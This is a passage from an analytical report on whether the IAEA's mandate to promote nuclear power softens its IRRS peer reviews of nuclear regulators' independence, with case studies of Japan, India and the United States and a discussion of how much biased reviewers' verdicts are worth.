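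Using reviewers from national regulators is the procedure's best protection against bias from the IAEA's promotional mandate. These reviewers don't work for the Director General, and their own agencies must be separate from promoters. They have other reasons to be lenient, since their own agency may be reviewed next. Some also come from countries whose companies export reactors. France, Russia and the United States all had officials on the China team, although selling reactors is not a regulator's job.

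The IAEA's own influence runs mainly through one person, the coordinator, a staff member who stays with the mission from beginning to end. By the IAEA's account, the coordinator:

- recruits the team;
- agrees the policy topics with the team leader;
- briefs the reviewers on national issues and "sensitive areas", and on the form and content expected of their work;
- receives the host's comments and, with the team leader, reviews the final text.

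If a wish at IAEA headquarters to see nuclear power expand did influence a review, it would most likely do so through the coordinator. A coordinator could recruit a lenient team leader, or discourage questions about a regulator's ties to its ministry by describing them as sensitive. Coordinators belong to the safety department, which should reduce this risk, but that department also takes part in events about expanding nuclear power. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) lists an October 2024 conference, which the safety department ran jointly with the nuclear energy department, on conditions for the "accelerated safe and secure development and deployment" of small reactors. Two months earlier, the IAEA had held a workshop for Caribbean states on how to organise an "effectively independent" regulator. Officials can do both kinds of work honestly, and there is no public case of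 a coordinator pressuring a team to help the industry.

### Interviews, findings and the host's comments

The mission lasts 9 to 15 days. Reviewers read documents, interview officials and watch inspectors at work. They also hold policy discussions on topics the host chooses, and the IAEA may add others. Because these discussions are for exchanging experience, a team could use one to discuss a ministry's pressure on the regulator when it should have made a formal finding. A team can also do both, as in Japan, where it discussed the relations between the regulator, its ministry and the energy agency as a policy topic and issued findings in the same chapter of its report.

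The review team's most consequential choice is whether to draft a finding as a recommendation, a suggestion or a good practice. The IAEA's *Frequently Asked Questions* reserves recommendations for cases where key elements of the safety requirements are "missing, incomplete, or inadequately implemented", and the team words them as things the host "should" do. Suggestions cover improvements unrelated to any failure to comply, and the team words them as things the host "should consider". A good practice must be outstanding and worth copying elsewhere. The team has to cite the basis for each finding, so a reader can at least look up the requirement and dispute the finding.

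Independence is a safety requirement, so a regulator that lacks it should receive a recommendation. But the review team must first judge whether the regulator is "effectively" independent. If the team decides that it is, despite an awkward position in government, the requirement is met and the team can offer at most a suggestion. That judgement may rest on a few interviews, and in the published report a suggestion differs from a recommendation by the word "consider".

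IRRS reports would be softly worded even if the IAEA had no interest in nuclear growth. In the Japanese report, the IAEA called the service "neither an inspection nor an audit" and described it as a way for regulators to learn from each other. It also warned readers not to compare the number of findings between countries. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines for the Preparation and Conduct* (2013), which the present guidelines replaced, said there is "no absolute measure" of whether a regulatory system is adequate. Peers who review each other on those terms will tend to write politely. A reviewer who softened a finding to help the host's reactor programme would choose much the same words, so the text alone can't show the motive.

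The host reads the preliminary report during the mission and comments on it, officially to correct facts. It can comment again a few weeks later. The IAEA says that findings usually don't change at this second stage, but that statement doesn't cover how often they change at the first. In Japan, two liaison officers from the regulator attended the review team's opening meeting, where the reviewers shared their first impressions. The team handed over draft notes on 30 June 2007, and the IAEA issued the report on 20 December.

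### Publication and follow-up

The IAEA sends the final report to the government and encourages publication but doesn't require it. When Britain hosted a mission in October 2019, publication was "subject to ministerial agreement", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019). The department responsible for business and energy had requested the review.

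The IAEA counts 149 missions from 2006 to 2024, and a team has since visited Thailand. The IAEA links to the public reports but gives no total, so the share published is uncertain. In its mission calendar, the entries for the 2024 review of its own laboratories and for follow-ups in Lithuania, Romania and Greece each include a downloadable document. Four entries are far too few to estimate a publication rate for 149 missions, and three of them concern EU members.

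The missing total matters for any test of bias. If governments tend to withhold harsh reports, the published ones will look lenient even when the review teams were strict. Someone who read only the published reports could wrongly attribute that apparent leniency to the reviewers or their promotional mandate.

Two to four years after a review, if the host asks, a smaller team checks what has changed. Follow-up missions between 2018 and 2022 looked at 669 recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85% of them, though the rate for individual countries ranged from 50% to 98%. Many of the roughly 100 findings left open concerned new laws, or money and staff for the regulator, which a regulator can't provide for itself. These findings are also closely tied to independence, since a regulator that depends on a reluctant ministry for its budget can hardly ignore that ministry. A high closure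 rate is therefore good evidence that regulators improve their procedures after a review, but much weaker evidence that governments reduce their control over regulators.

### Reassurance as a form of promotion

The routes described so far all involve someone weakening the review, but a review can also help a nuclear programme just by taking place, even if every sentence in its report is accurate. Hibbs observes that vendor governments urge newcomers to host reviews because a refusal might look like concealment.

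Hibbs was writing about IAEA reviews in general, and a newcomer to nuclear power might host others besides the IRRS. The IAEA's Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review helps states judge whether they are ready to introduce or expand nuclear power, and is openly part of building a programme. An IRRS mission, which can include an optional module for newcomers, judges the regulator, whose job includes refusing approval. It would probably reassure a worried public more than an infrastructure review would.

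The IAEA can also reassure the public before it publishes its findings. Its 2019 mission to Britain ended on a Friday, and by the following Monday the team had said publicly that the country was committed to strengthening its regulatory framework. The report was not due until February or March. The statement may well have been true, but many more people will see such a headline than will read a technical report four months later, and the headline would have been much the same if the report had raised concerns about the regulator's independence.

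Hosts value this public reassurance even when no reactor sale is involved. The NRC has no promotional mandate, yet Gavrilas listed greater public confidence among the benefits of a mission, and Wright wrote that it would "strengthen public trust". Wanting reassurance is therefore not in itself a sign of a promotional mandate. If a reassured public then accepts a power plant, a neutral organiser gains nothing, but the plant counts as success for the IAEA under Article II of its Statute. Grossi made a connection of this kind when the IAEA announced the review of its laboratories, calling openness about gaps "especially important today, as the number of new nuclear projects continues to grow".

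There is a decent argument that the IAEA's promotional mandate makes its reviews stricter. They reassure people only if people believe them, and Hibbs traces the agency's authority over safety partly to the value of its expert missions, because it has so little legal power. If Fischer is right that nuclear power can't spread for long without safety, a promoter thinking thirty years ahead would want harsh reports wherever they were deserved. But accidents are rare and may come long after everyone involved has retired, while an adverse finding annoys a government, and perhaps a vendor, this year. In any single review, the incentive to be strict is therefore probably weaker than the incentive to avoid giving offence. Hibbs is sceptical of critics who see a fundamental conflict, and compares the IAEA's task of separating promotion from regulation to the one facing every country with nuclear power.

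### Evidence that would separate promotional bias from other leniency

Finding a soft report would not settle why it was soft. The possible causes do predict softness in different places, however:

| Cause | Where findings on independence would be softest |
|---|---|
| Need for the host's consent | Hosts that could easily refuse a review, and less so EU members |
| Courtesy among regulators | Criticism of the regulator's own work, more than criticism of its government |
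| Deference to powerful members | Large states, including those with no plans to build |
| Promotional mandate | States planning or building reactors, including small ones |

The row on courtesy needs qualifying, because a finding that a regulator lacks independence mainly criticises its government, and the regulator may welcome it as an argument for more power or a bigger budget. Staffing was among the most common subjects of findings between 2018 and 2022, so teams are evidently willing to tell governments to spend more. If the same teams were frank about staffing but vague about the regulator's separation from promoters, courtesy would be a poor explanation. The IAEA's promotional mandate would be a better one, but so would a wish to stay out of the host country's politics.

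Comparisons within a single mission would help too. A full review covers hospitals and radioactive waste as well as power plants, with the same reviewers and host country throughout. If the reviewers apply the independence requirement more strictly to the regulator of medical radiation than to the regulator of reactors, the need for the host's consent can't explain the difference. The political importance of reactors still could, so the comparison would have to include countries that are closing their plants.

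Another test is to compare findings over time. The standard dates from 2016 and the procedure from 2018, and the IAEA's advocacy grew markedly after 2020. If advocacy affects reviewers, they should have judged comparable arrangements more mildly in recent years, especially in countries with new projects. A researcher would also need the unpublished reports, because a change in which reports governments release could produce the same trend.

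The most direct evidence would be the team's first draft, the host's comments, the coordinator's edits and the final report, which together would show who softened a finding. A change that the host requested points to consent as the cause, while one that the reviewers made among themselves points to courtesy or honest doubt. Promotional bias would look like an edit by the IAEA's own staff that no fact required and no host had requested, in a country where a reactor was waiting for approval.

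## What the IAEA has said about regulators in Japan, India and the United States

Without a team's drafts, an outsider has to work from the final reports. In Japan in 2007 and in India in 2015, the nuclear regulator answered to the same part of government that promoted nuclear power. Both IRRS teams believed that the regulator made its own decisions anyway. The team in Japan made only a suggestion about the arrangement, but the team in India issued a recommendation, meaning the country did not fully meet the international requirement. The United States raises a different problem, because its government has changed the regulator a great deal since an IRRS team last examined how it oversees reactors.

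### Japan in 2007

The mission to Japan ran from 25 to 30 June 2007. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led a team of ten experts from nine countries. At Japan's request, they looked only at the safety of nuclear power plants. The regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which Japan had created in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Formally, NISA was a special agency attached to another part of METI, the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy.

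The IAEA team wrote that METI and the energy agency were both "engaged in setting energy policy and promoting nuclear energy". NISA, the regulator, held its powers by delegation from the METI minister, who also signed the reactor licences. The standard then in force required a regulator to be effectively independent of bodies charged with promotion, and METI was such a body by the team's own description. The obvious question was therefore whether NISA was effectively independent of METI.

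The team found NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency and suggested that Japan could make this clearer in its legislation in future, but it did not say whether NISA was independent of METI as a whole. It came closest when it noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. That requirement was worth having, but it left the minister, who also ran the ministry that wanted the plants, to decide whether a conflict existed.

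NISA's staffing should have made the team more doubtful. About 350 people there worked on nuclear safety. One of the two main groups, the "policy makers", had mostly joined METI from university. They normally stayed at NISA for at least three years and expected to work in several of the ministry's departments over their careers. An official who may soon work for the energy agency, or for a colleague from it, has a reason not to make enemies there. The team treated rotation mainly as a loss of knowledge, and suggested different patterns so that NISA would keep more experience. The other group, the "experts", came mostly from the private sector in mid-career, including from reactor makers and operators.

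Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a council in the Cabinet Office with about 110 staff, provided a second check. It reviewed NISA's licensing work and could make recommendations to the METI minister in the prime minister's name. This was a real safeguard and may have made NISA's position seem less worrying. But the team recorded that the bodies involved had always reached consensus, so no conflicting positions had emerged. That could mean that NISA's work was good or that the second check was weak.

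The team thought that NISA tended to "direct and overrule" the power companies without hearing them out, which was nearly the opposite of the worry about NISA's relations with industry that later became famous. It praised NISA's "relationship management" programme, which included meetings between NISA's head and the presidents of the power companies, as reflecting best practice. The five matters that the team listed in its summary as deserving high priority included frank, open and formal relations with industry, but not NISA's position in relation to its ministry.

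The team also recorded that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those its plants were designed to survive. Companies took measures against such accidents voluntarily, at the regulator's strong request.

### The Diet commission's verdict

In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up an independent investigation commission, which reported in July 2012. In the official English text, the commission called the accident "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". It called the regulators' independence from politicians, the ministries promoting nuclear energy and the operators "a mockery".

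The commission also used the term "regulatory capture", which it attributed to the regulators' lack of expertise. It criticised them for letting operators apply regulations voluntarily, and said that NISA's position inside METI had made matters worse. On each of these points, it either disagreed with the IRRS team or took far more seriously something the team had only recorded.

This doesn't prove that the IRRS team softened its report. The commission was investigating after the accident and looking for someone to blame. It could legally demand documents, and it interviewed more than 1,100 people, while the reviewers had six days and relied largely on what NISA showed them. Much of the commission's case also concerned TEPCO's influence. A team that asks whether a regulator is separate from a ministry that promotes nuclear power could easily miss a company that delays new rules through its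 trade association.

Lack of evidence only partly explains the 2007 team's mild conclusion about independence. The team reported that NISA sat inside METI, that its officials rotated through the ministry and that companies' measures against severe accidents were voluntary. A stricter team could have made a recommendation based on the same facts.

Japan never requested a follow-up to the 2007 mission, so no one returned to check on the suggestion. A follow-up would have given a second group of foreign regulators a reason to look at METI before the accident. It might not have changed anything, though, because the 2007 team had not told Japan that it was failing to meet the requirement on independence.

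In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which it placed outside METI. The IAEA's next review team had 19 experts from 17 countries and stayed for nearly two weeks, according to the *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016). Its review covered research reactors, fuel plants, waste and radiation sources as well as power plants. The team recognised as a good practice that the government had established the NRA as "a new effective independent and transparent regulatory body with increased powers".

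The praise was probably deserved, since the structural change was real. It was also convenient, because many Japanese reactors were waiting to restart and the IAEA team wrote that the NRA's strict and open handling of applications was helping to restore public trust. But the team also advised Japan to change the law so that the NRA could inspect more effectively, and to encourage a more questioning attitude in both the regulator and the companies. This time Japan hosted a follow-up, in 2020, and another mission came in 2026.

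The same people sometimes take part in these reviews in different roles. Philippe Jamet, who led the 2016 team as a French regulator, had given the closing remarks in Tokyo in 2007 as director of the IAEA division responsible for nuclear installations. His experience was surely useful, but he was not a complete outsider to the earlier verdict.

### India in 2015

India's regulator is the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), which the government set up by an order in 1983. It reported to India's Atomic Energy Commission, which makes nuclear policy. Through the Department of Atomic Energy, the Commission also governed the state companies that build and run reactors, including the Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL). The arrangement was much like Japan's in 2007, with one body above both the regulator and the industry.

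The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to India* (2015) covers a twelve-day mission that March. Eleven regulators from nine countries took part, led by Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian regulator, and they again looked only at power plants. India then had 21 reactors operating and seven under construction, and it expected much more growth.

The team met the Commission's chair and the head of NPCIL separately. The chair said that the Commission did not influence, interfere with or supervise the AERB's decisions, and the head of NPCIL agreed that regulation was independent. The team noticed no instance of anyone compromising the AERB's independence in practice. It noted that the AERB had the necessary legal powers and no duties other than regulating safety, and concluded that the regulator had "functional independence".

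A regulator's superior is not the best person to ask whether he puts pressure on it, and the team might have learned more from former AERB staff. But unlike the team in Japan, this team did not base its conclusion on its good impression of the people. It reasoned that the industry and the regulator were not clearly separated, because both reported to the Commission, and that this could compromise the AERB in future. It recommended that the government "embed in law" the AERB as an independent regulator, separate from bodies that could unduly influence it.

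The team in India believed that the country's regulator was independent in practice, so it could have made a suggestion instead of a recommendation if it had followed the reasoning of the report on Japan. Japan should probably have received a recommendation under the reasoning of the report on India. The teams applied different editions of the standard, but the team in Japan used the older one, which was more explicit about separating regulators from promoters.

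The recommendation was also fairly easy for the Indian government to accept, because the government already planned to create a separate regulator. In September 2011 it had introduced a bill to establish a Nuclear Safety Regulatory Authority. The bill lapsed when the parliament ended, but officials were preparing to introduce it again. India's national auditor, the CAG, had examined the AERB's legal status in *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012) and had taken the view that an independent regulator should be created in law. A parliamentary committee had made a similar point.

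The Safety Review Committee for Operating Plants monitored the plants and enforced safety rules. It was the highest committee for operating plants below the AERB's board. The IAEA team found that NPCIL, the company that ran the plants, was a full member of the committee, and that the committee usually decided by consensus. In effect, NPCIL helped to decide what the AERB would require of it. Much of the AERB's continuous supervision went through such committees because its programme of on-site inspections was limited.

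The team listed other possible conflicts of interest. A government research centre gave technical advice to both the AERB and the operator. An agreement barred the same expert from working for both sides at once, but the team thought the arrangement relied heavily on the integrity of managers. The AERB also recruited from power plants and used retired plant employees on some committees, without a formal policy on conflicts of interest. Recruits from the plants trained for at least two years, which the AERB considered a cooling-off period.

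The team wrote in its analysis that the AERB should clarify that outside members of the committees could only provide information. In its formal recommendation, which was much vaguer, the team asked the AERB to "review the implementation of its policy and existing arrangements" to maintain its independence. The AERB could do that and still let the operator vote or, since the committee seldom voted, take part in reaching consensus.

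The AERB was also financially dependent. Its request for 134 more full-time employees for 2012 to 2017 had to go to the government through the Commission, and was still pending in March 2015. The team was confident that the increase would come, and it was partly right, because the government later gave the AERB more resources. But a regulator that has to request staff through the body that also governs the industry may still be reluctant to displease that body.

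### What Indians heard about the 2015 report

People in India drew opposite conclusions from the mission. On the day it ended, the journalist Pallava Bagla reported for the broadcaster NDTV that, according to the draft report, India's atomic regulator "is not independent" (Bagla, 2015). The team had not gone that far. The IAEA listed both recommendations on independence in its press release.

The government described the mission's findings differently depending on what it was asked. In April 2015, members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, asked whether the IAEA had recommended more independence for the AERB. The minister of state Jitendra Singh replied that the mission had acknowledged the AERB's functional independence and recommended putting that independence into law (Lok Sabha, *Inspection of Nuclear Sites*, 2015). Another answer, in the records of the Parliament of India,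 listed both recommendations.

In July 2016 the opposition politician Shashi Tharoor asked whether the IAEA had concluded that the AERB lacked the necessary autonomy. Singh answered "No Sir" and cited the finding of functional independence (Lok Sabha, *Independent Nuclear Safety Authority*, 2016). He did not mention the recommendation, but added that the government was working on a new bill to make the regulator legally independent.

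Singh's answer was accurate but incomplete. The team had not concluded that the AERB lacked autonomy in practice, but Tharoor would have learned more from its recommendation than from its praise. Because the team had written both, Singh could choose which to cite. This is a weakness of judging independence in two parts. "Functional independence" reasonably described what the reviewers had seen in twelve days, but a government could also quote the phrase to end the discussion.

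### The follow-up of 2022

Jammal led a second team to India in June 2022, with seven experts from five countries. In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to India* (2022), the team closed 11 of the 13 recommendations and 20 of the 21 suggestions from 2015. It left open the recommendation to put the AERB's independence into law. The report labels this finding a suggestion in one place, evidently by mistake, since the team calls it a recommendation throughout its discussion.

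By then the government had dropped the bill for a separate authority. A new committee had proposed amending the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 to make the AERB a statutory body, but the proposal was not public and the team could not examine it in detail. The reviewers wrote that a statutory regulator would go "a great distance" towards meeting the requirement, but that they did not know enough about this proposal to judge whether it would deal sufficiently with the problem.

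Appeals against AERB decisions went to the Atomic Energy Commission. The 2015 team had mentioned this and noted that people could also go to court, as opponents of the Kudankulam plant had done without success. The 2022 team was told that the Commission's review would not weaken the AERB's safety decisions, but it could not confirm how far the Commission's oversight went. It called this an outstanding concern, which is fairly strong language for an IRRS report.

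The IAEA team was less strict about two other recommendations to the government, on a national safety policy and on radioactive waste. It closed both although the documents were still drafts. Officials had submitted them for approval in August 2021, and the team was confident they would be signed soon. Yet it left open a recommendation and a suggestion to the AERB because the AERB's documents were still drafts. The team trusted the government's drafts more than the regulator's, though it may have had good reasons.

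It also closed the recommendation on the AERB's dealings with the companies it regulated. It cited a new inspection directorate, more frequent inspections, a separate directorate for radiation protection, and the existing agreement with the research centre. A newer procedure required outside committee members to declare no conflict of interest. It's hard to see how an NPCIL manager could sign that declaration and then help decide what NPCIL must do, so the procedure may have ended the problem. But the team did not mention, in explaining the closure, whether NPCIL was still a full member of the committee. That membership was the most striking fact behind the original recommendation.

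The IAEA's publicity was milder than its report. Its press release at the end of the mission quoted Jammal as saying that the AERB "has acted on all of the recommendations and suggestions" of 2015 (IAEA, 2022). This could be literally true, since the open recommendation asked the government to act, not the AERB. But the IAEA did not mention in the release that the recommendation remained open, and readers would probably assume that India had dealt with it. The full report's opening summary gives only the number of findings closed, and the fact that the regulator still lacked independence in law appears only in the first chapter.

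IAEA staff have more control over a press release than over a finding by visiting regulators, so a strict report with a soft announcement is roughly what one might expect if the organisation wanted to avoid trouble more than the reviewers did. But the IAEA could have wanted to avoid trouble simply because India had invited it. A release about a follow-up also naturally dwells on progress, and in 2015 the IAEA had publicised the same recommendation without apparent difficulty.

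### The SHANTI Act and the choice of the board

India gave the AERB a statutory basis in December 2025, ten years after the recommendation, through the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. India's public broadcaster reported that the law replaced the 1962 Act and allows private companies to build, own and operate nuclear plants under licence (News On AIR, 2025). According to Chambers' *Nuclear Energy Act Transforming India's Nuclear Energy Landscape*, the government published the law in the official gazette on 21 December and can bring different parts into force on different dates.

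The recommendation had asked for a regulator that was embedded in law and separate from bodies that could unduly influence it. The Act clearly embeds the AERB in law, but its separation is disputed because of who chooses its leaders. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Summary SHANTI Bill 2025*, the board has a chairperson, one other full-time member and up to seven part-time members. The central government appoints them on the advice of a selection committee formed by the Atomic Energy Commission, which used to supervise the AERB.

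There is a case for this arrangement. Some public authority has to appoint a regulator, and the Commission knows who is competent. Executives normally appoint regulators elsewhere too. American presidents nominate the members of the NRC, though the Senate has to confirm them. A board member with a statutory position may also feel freer than an official whose organisation exists only by government order.

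The objection is that the Commission can influence decisions by choosing who makes them. If it prefers candidates who are unlikely to cause difficulty, it never needs to interfere with them afterwards, and a review team that looks for instances of interference, as the 2015 team did, would find none. The law also requires the two full-time members to be eminent in the field of nuclear energy. In 2015 the AERB recruited mainly through training schools run by the Department of Atomic Energy, so many of the eligible people will probably have spent their careers close to the Department.

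In August 2026, India's Supreme Court asked the government to clarify how it appoints the AERB's members and whether there is a conflict of interest, according to the Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Seeks Centre Clarification On Compensation Powers Under SHANTI Act* (2026). The case mainly concerns limits on compensation after an accident. The request is not a ruling, but it shows that the argument about independence continued after the passage of the statute that was supposed to end it.

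That same month, World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reported that the Department of Atomic Energy had published draft rules and regulations under the Act. The department drafting the detailed rules is therefore the one closest to the state nuclear companies. A future IRRS team would have reason to examine those rules, particularly on appeals, before closing the recommendation. It would also have reason to examine the AERB's independence from the arriving private operators, which is a new question because in 2015 the AERB had to keep its distance mainly from other parts of the state.

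### The United States and Executive Order 14300

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, on 23 May 2025. It set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 gigawatts by 2050. To support that goal, the order requires the NRC to decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate new reactors, and within a year on applications to keep existing ones running. The NRC must also revise its regulations wholesale and reorganise its staff.

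The order also directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. Many exposure limits are based on this assumption. Scientists disagree about the effects of very small doses, so reviewing the model is not in itself a sign of capture. But the instruction came in an order whose stated aim was to build more reactors, which is less reassuring.

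The change to the NRC's purpose affects its independence most directly. The order requires the NRC, in its licensing work, to consider the benefits of more nuclear power for the economy and national security, along with safety, health and the environment. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology. In 1974, however, Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission so that the regulator would not have to weigh safety against the growth of nuclear power, and the order brings back some of that weighing. Supporters can fairly argue that a deadline doesn't oblige anyone to approve an unsafe plant, and that a regulator that ignores the harm delay can do will make poor decisions.

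The reports on Japan and India suggest what an IRRS team would ask about this. The 2015 team found India's AERB functionally independent partly because its only task was regulating safety. By the same reasoning, an instruction to consider the economic benefits of the industry would count against the NRC. The team would also have to ask whether the White House, which now reviews the NRC's rules and dismissed a commissioner in June 2025, has interests that could unduly influence safety decisions. The team might still conclude that the NRC was effectively independent, because it remains a separate agency with a legal duty to protect the public, but the question would need more than a routine check.

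An IRRS team is unlikely to examine that question soon. A team last reviewed American reactor regulation in 2014, and the NRC will not request another mission until November 2028, so the next would probably arrive in 2030 or 2031. By then the NRC may have been licensing new reactors under the new rules for several years.

Other governments can question the United States sooner, through the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but they debate the answers in private. No review has taken place during this long gap, so the gap is not an example of a lenient review.

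### Which explanations fit

The missions to Japan and India produced four quite different results on independence:

| Mission | Position of the regulator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2007 | Inside a ministry that promoted nuclear energy | Suggestion to make independence clearer in law |
| India, 2015 | Under a commission that also governed the industry | Recommendation to put independence into law |
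| Japan, 2016 | New authority outside the promoting ministry | Good practice |
| India, 2022 | As in 2015, with a new law proposed | Recommendation left open |

India received the firmest finding, although it had seven reactors under construction in 2015 and planned many more. If the IAEA's promotional mandate made teams lenient, they should have been softest where governments were building reactors. The timing also doesn't fit a simple link between advocacy and leniency. The mildest verdict came in 2007 under Mohamed ElBaradei, who took pride in not preaching nuclear energy. The team in India made its recommendation under his successor, Yukiya Amano, who was more willing to promote it.

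The team that reviewed Japan gave NISA recommendations on training and workforce planning, but it was gentle about NISA's place in government, which NISA had no power to change. Courtesy among regulators does not explain this very well. A promotional mandate could, but so could a wish to stay out of Japanese politics, or deference to Japan, one of the IAEA's largest funders. Nothing in the report favours one of these explanations over the others.

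Japan and India had both invited their reviewers and could have declined, so the need for consent cannot explain why the results differed in 2007 and 2015. It explains the missing Japanese follow-up and the long American gap much better. It may also have subtly affected the Indian review, since the team was firmest about a reform the government already supported and vaguest about the operator's seat on the AERB's committee.

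The simplest explanation for the difference between Japan and India is the Fukushima accident. After 2011, every regulator knew what had happened in a country whose nuclear regulator was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and few would have wanted to sign another report like the one from 2007. This explanation bears on the IAEA's mandate only in suggesting that a team's judgement depends heavily on what its members already fear.

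All three cases can be explained without the promotional mandate, though it could have contributed to the 2007 verdict on Japan or the 2022 press release on India. These cases are not enough to establish whether the mandate affects reviews. The three countries are a poor sample of the 149 missions because they are well known partly for something that went wrong or became controversial, and in each case several possible causes would have had the same effect.

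A count of independence findings across all the published reports would be better evidence, but only if it also recorded each regulator's place in its government and how the team's written verdict compared with what it found there. Totals alone would group the mild suggestion Japan received in 2007 with suggestions to countries whose regulators were already well separated from promoters. The comparison would show whether similar arrangements received similar verdicts, and whether countries with reactors on order were the exceptions.

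## How much a verdict is worth when the reviewer has a second duty

The public record does not settle whether the IAEA's promotional mandate softens its reviews. How far readers can trust a review that might be lenient depends heavily on its verdict, because a degree of leniency that makes a clean report nearly worthless can leave an adverse finding as convincing as before.

### The value of biased advice

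In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. He found that, under certain reasonable conditions, it makes sense to seek out biased sources, even if their advice costs no less than neutral advice and has no value in itself. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy. A biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If a general who nearly always favours intervention advises against one, a president has good reason to stop and think, whereas the president would have learned very little from the general's support.

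Newspaper readers seem to give less weight to an endorsement when the paper's leaning made it likely. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat moved fewer voters than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper, and that the reverse held for Republicans. According to a Brown University summary, *Endorsements matter but voters are wise to media bias* (2011), the Dallas Morning News persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch when it endorsed George W. Bush over Al Gore. The Denver Post persuaded about 3% when it endorsed Gore, which the researchers had given only a 35% chance of happening.

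A sensible person should accept only so much bias. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who may keep a better-informed but more biased adviser, and may even drop a less biased one so that the informed adviser stays truthful. If the bias keeps growing, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser too. The IAEA is in roughly the informed adviser's position, since few other organisations could bring regulators from 17 countries to examine a nuclear regulator.

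### A worked example

Invented figures can illustrate how leniency affects each kind of verdict. Suppose 300 of 1,000 regulators are captured and the other 700 are sound. A neutral reviewer makes adverse findings against about 70% of the captured regulators and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. A lenient reviewer makes adverse findings against only about 20% of the captured regulators and 2% of the sound ones.

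| | Neutral reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings about captured regulators | 210 | 60 |
| Adverse findings about sound regulators | 70 | 14 |
| Clean reports on captured regulators | 90 | 240 |
| Clean reports on sound regulators | 630 | 686 |
| Chance of capture after a clean report | 12.5% | about 26% |
| Chance of capture after an adverse finding | 75% | about 81% |

The neutral reviewer issues 720 clean reports, of which 90, or 12.5%, go to captured regulators. A reader who initially put the risk of capture at 30% can therefore lower that estimate to 12.5% after a clean report. The lenient reviewer issues 926 clean reports, of which 240 go to captured regulators, so the same reader can lower the estimate only to about 26%, which is hardly worth the cost of the mission. A reader who mistook the lenient reviewer for a neutral one would be worse off than with no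 review, because they would put the risk at 12.5% when it is about 26%.

The lenient reviewer makes only 74 adverse findings, but 60 are correct, so they are slightly more reliable than the neutral reviewer's. However, 240 captured regulators escape criticism, compared with 90 under the neutral reviewer. Leniency therefore undermines reassurance more than criticism, and governments mostly want reassurance from a review.

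How far this holds depends on how the reviewer is lenient. In the example, the lenient reviewer demands stronger evidence before criticising anyone, which removes a larger share of false alarms than of true ones. If it instead reached the same conclusions as the neutral reviewer and then dropped five out of every seven adverse findings at random, the chance of capture after an adverse finding would be 75%, the same as with the neutral reviewer, and the chance after a clean report would still be about 26%.

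Criticism loses value when the reviewer is selective. A reviewer that spares its friends and is harsh on countries that have fallen out of favour might make adverse findings about 20% of captured regulators and 8% of sound ones. An adverse finding would then imply only a 52% chance that the regulator is captured, because it would partly reflect the country's standing with the reviewer.

If the IAEA is biased, it presumably favours its hosts and nuclear growth. Its 2015 recommendation to India therefore deserves considerable weight, and its mild verdict on Japan in 2007 should have reassured people very little. Both conclusions hold without proof of bias, as long as the reader thinks leniency fairly likely and has no reason to suspect that it is selective.

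### Agencies with several goals

The example assumes that a second duty makes a reviewer lenient. Research on American government agencies gives this some support, but also suggests that a second duty could do a different kind of damage.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, takes his theory from economists' work on principals, who delegate tasks, and agents, who carry them out. An agent will gladly do two tasks if doing one makes the other easier, but has a reason to neglect one if they get in each other's way. An agent whose rewards depend on results will also put more effort into the results that a superior can measure accurately. The theory therefore implies that agencies will systematically neglect hard-to-measure goals that conflict with easily measured ones.

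Biber stresses that this can happen without capture or laziness, and even if the agency's staff want exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress can't be sure of that and rewards what it can see. His example is the US Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber production ahead of its environmental duties. He also doubts that agencies can easily fix the problem by finding better measures, because their history and their staff's professional outlook get in the way.

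In these terms, Fischer and the IAEA's critics disagree about whether promoting nuclear power and strictly judging regulators help or hinder each other. The critics have some support, because the IAEA can count new nuclear countries, completed missions and closed findings, but nobody can easily check whether a team was right to call a regulator effectively independent. On Biber's account, effort on that judgement would slip first. But he was writing about agencies that answer to one principal, and the IAEA answers to governments that want different things from it.

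The best data come from *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a doctoral dissertation that grew into a book of the same name (Carrigan, 2017). Carrigan used scores that the White House budget office gave to almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He calculated an average score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies from 1,062 programmes, using only the part of the assessment that measured whether programmes achieved their goals.

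| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Combines regulation with another purpose | 38 | 47.9 |

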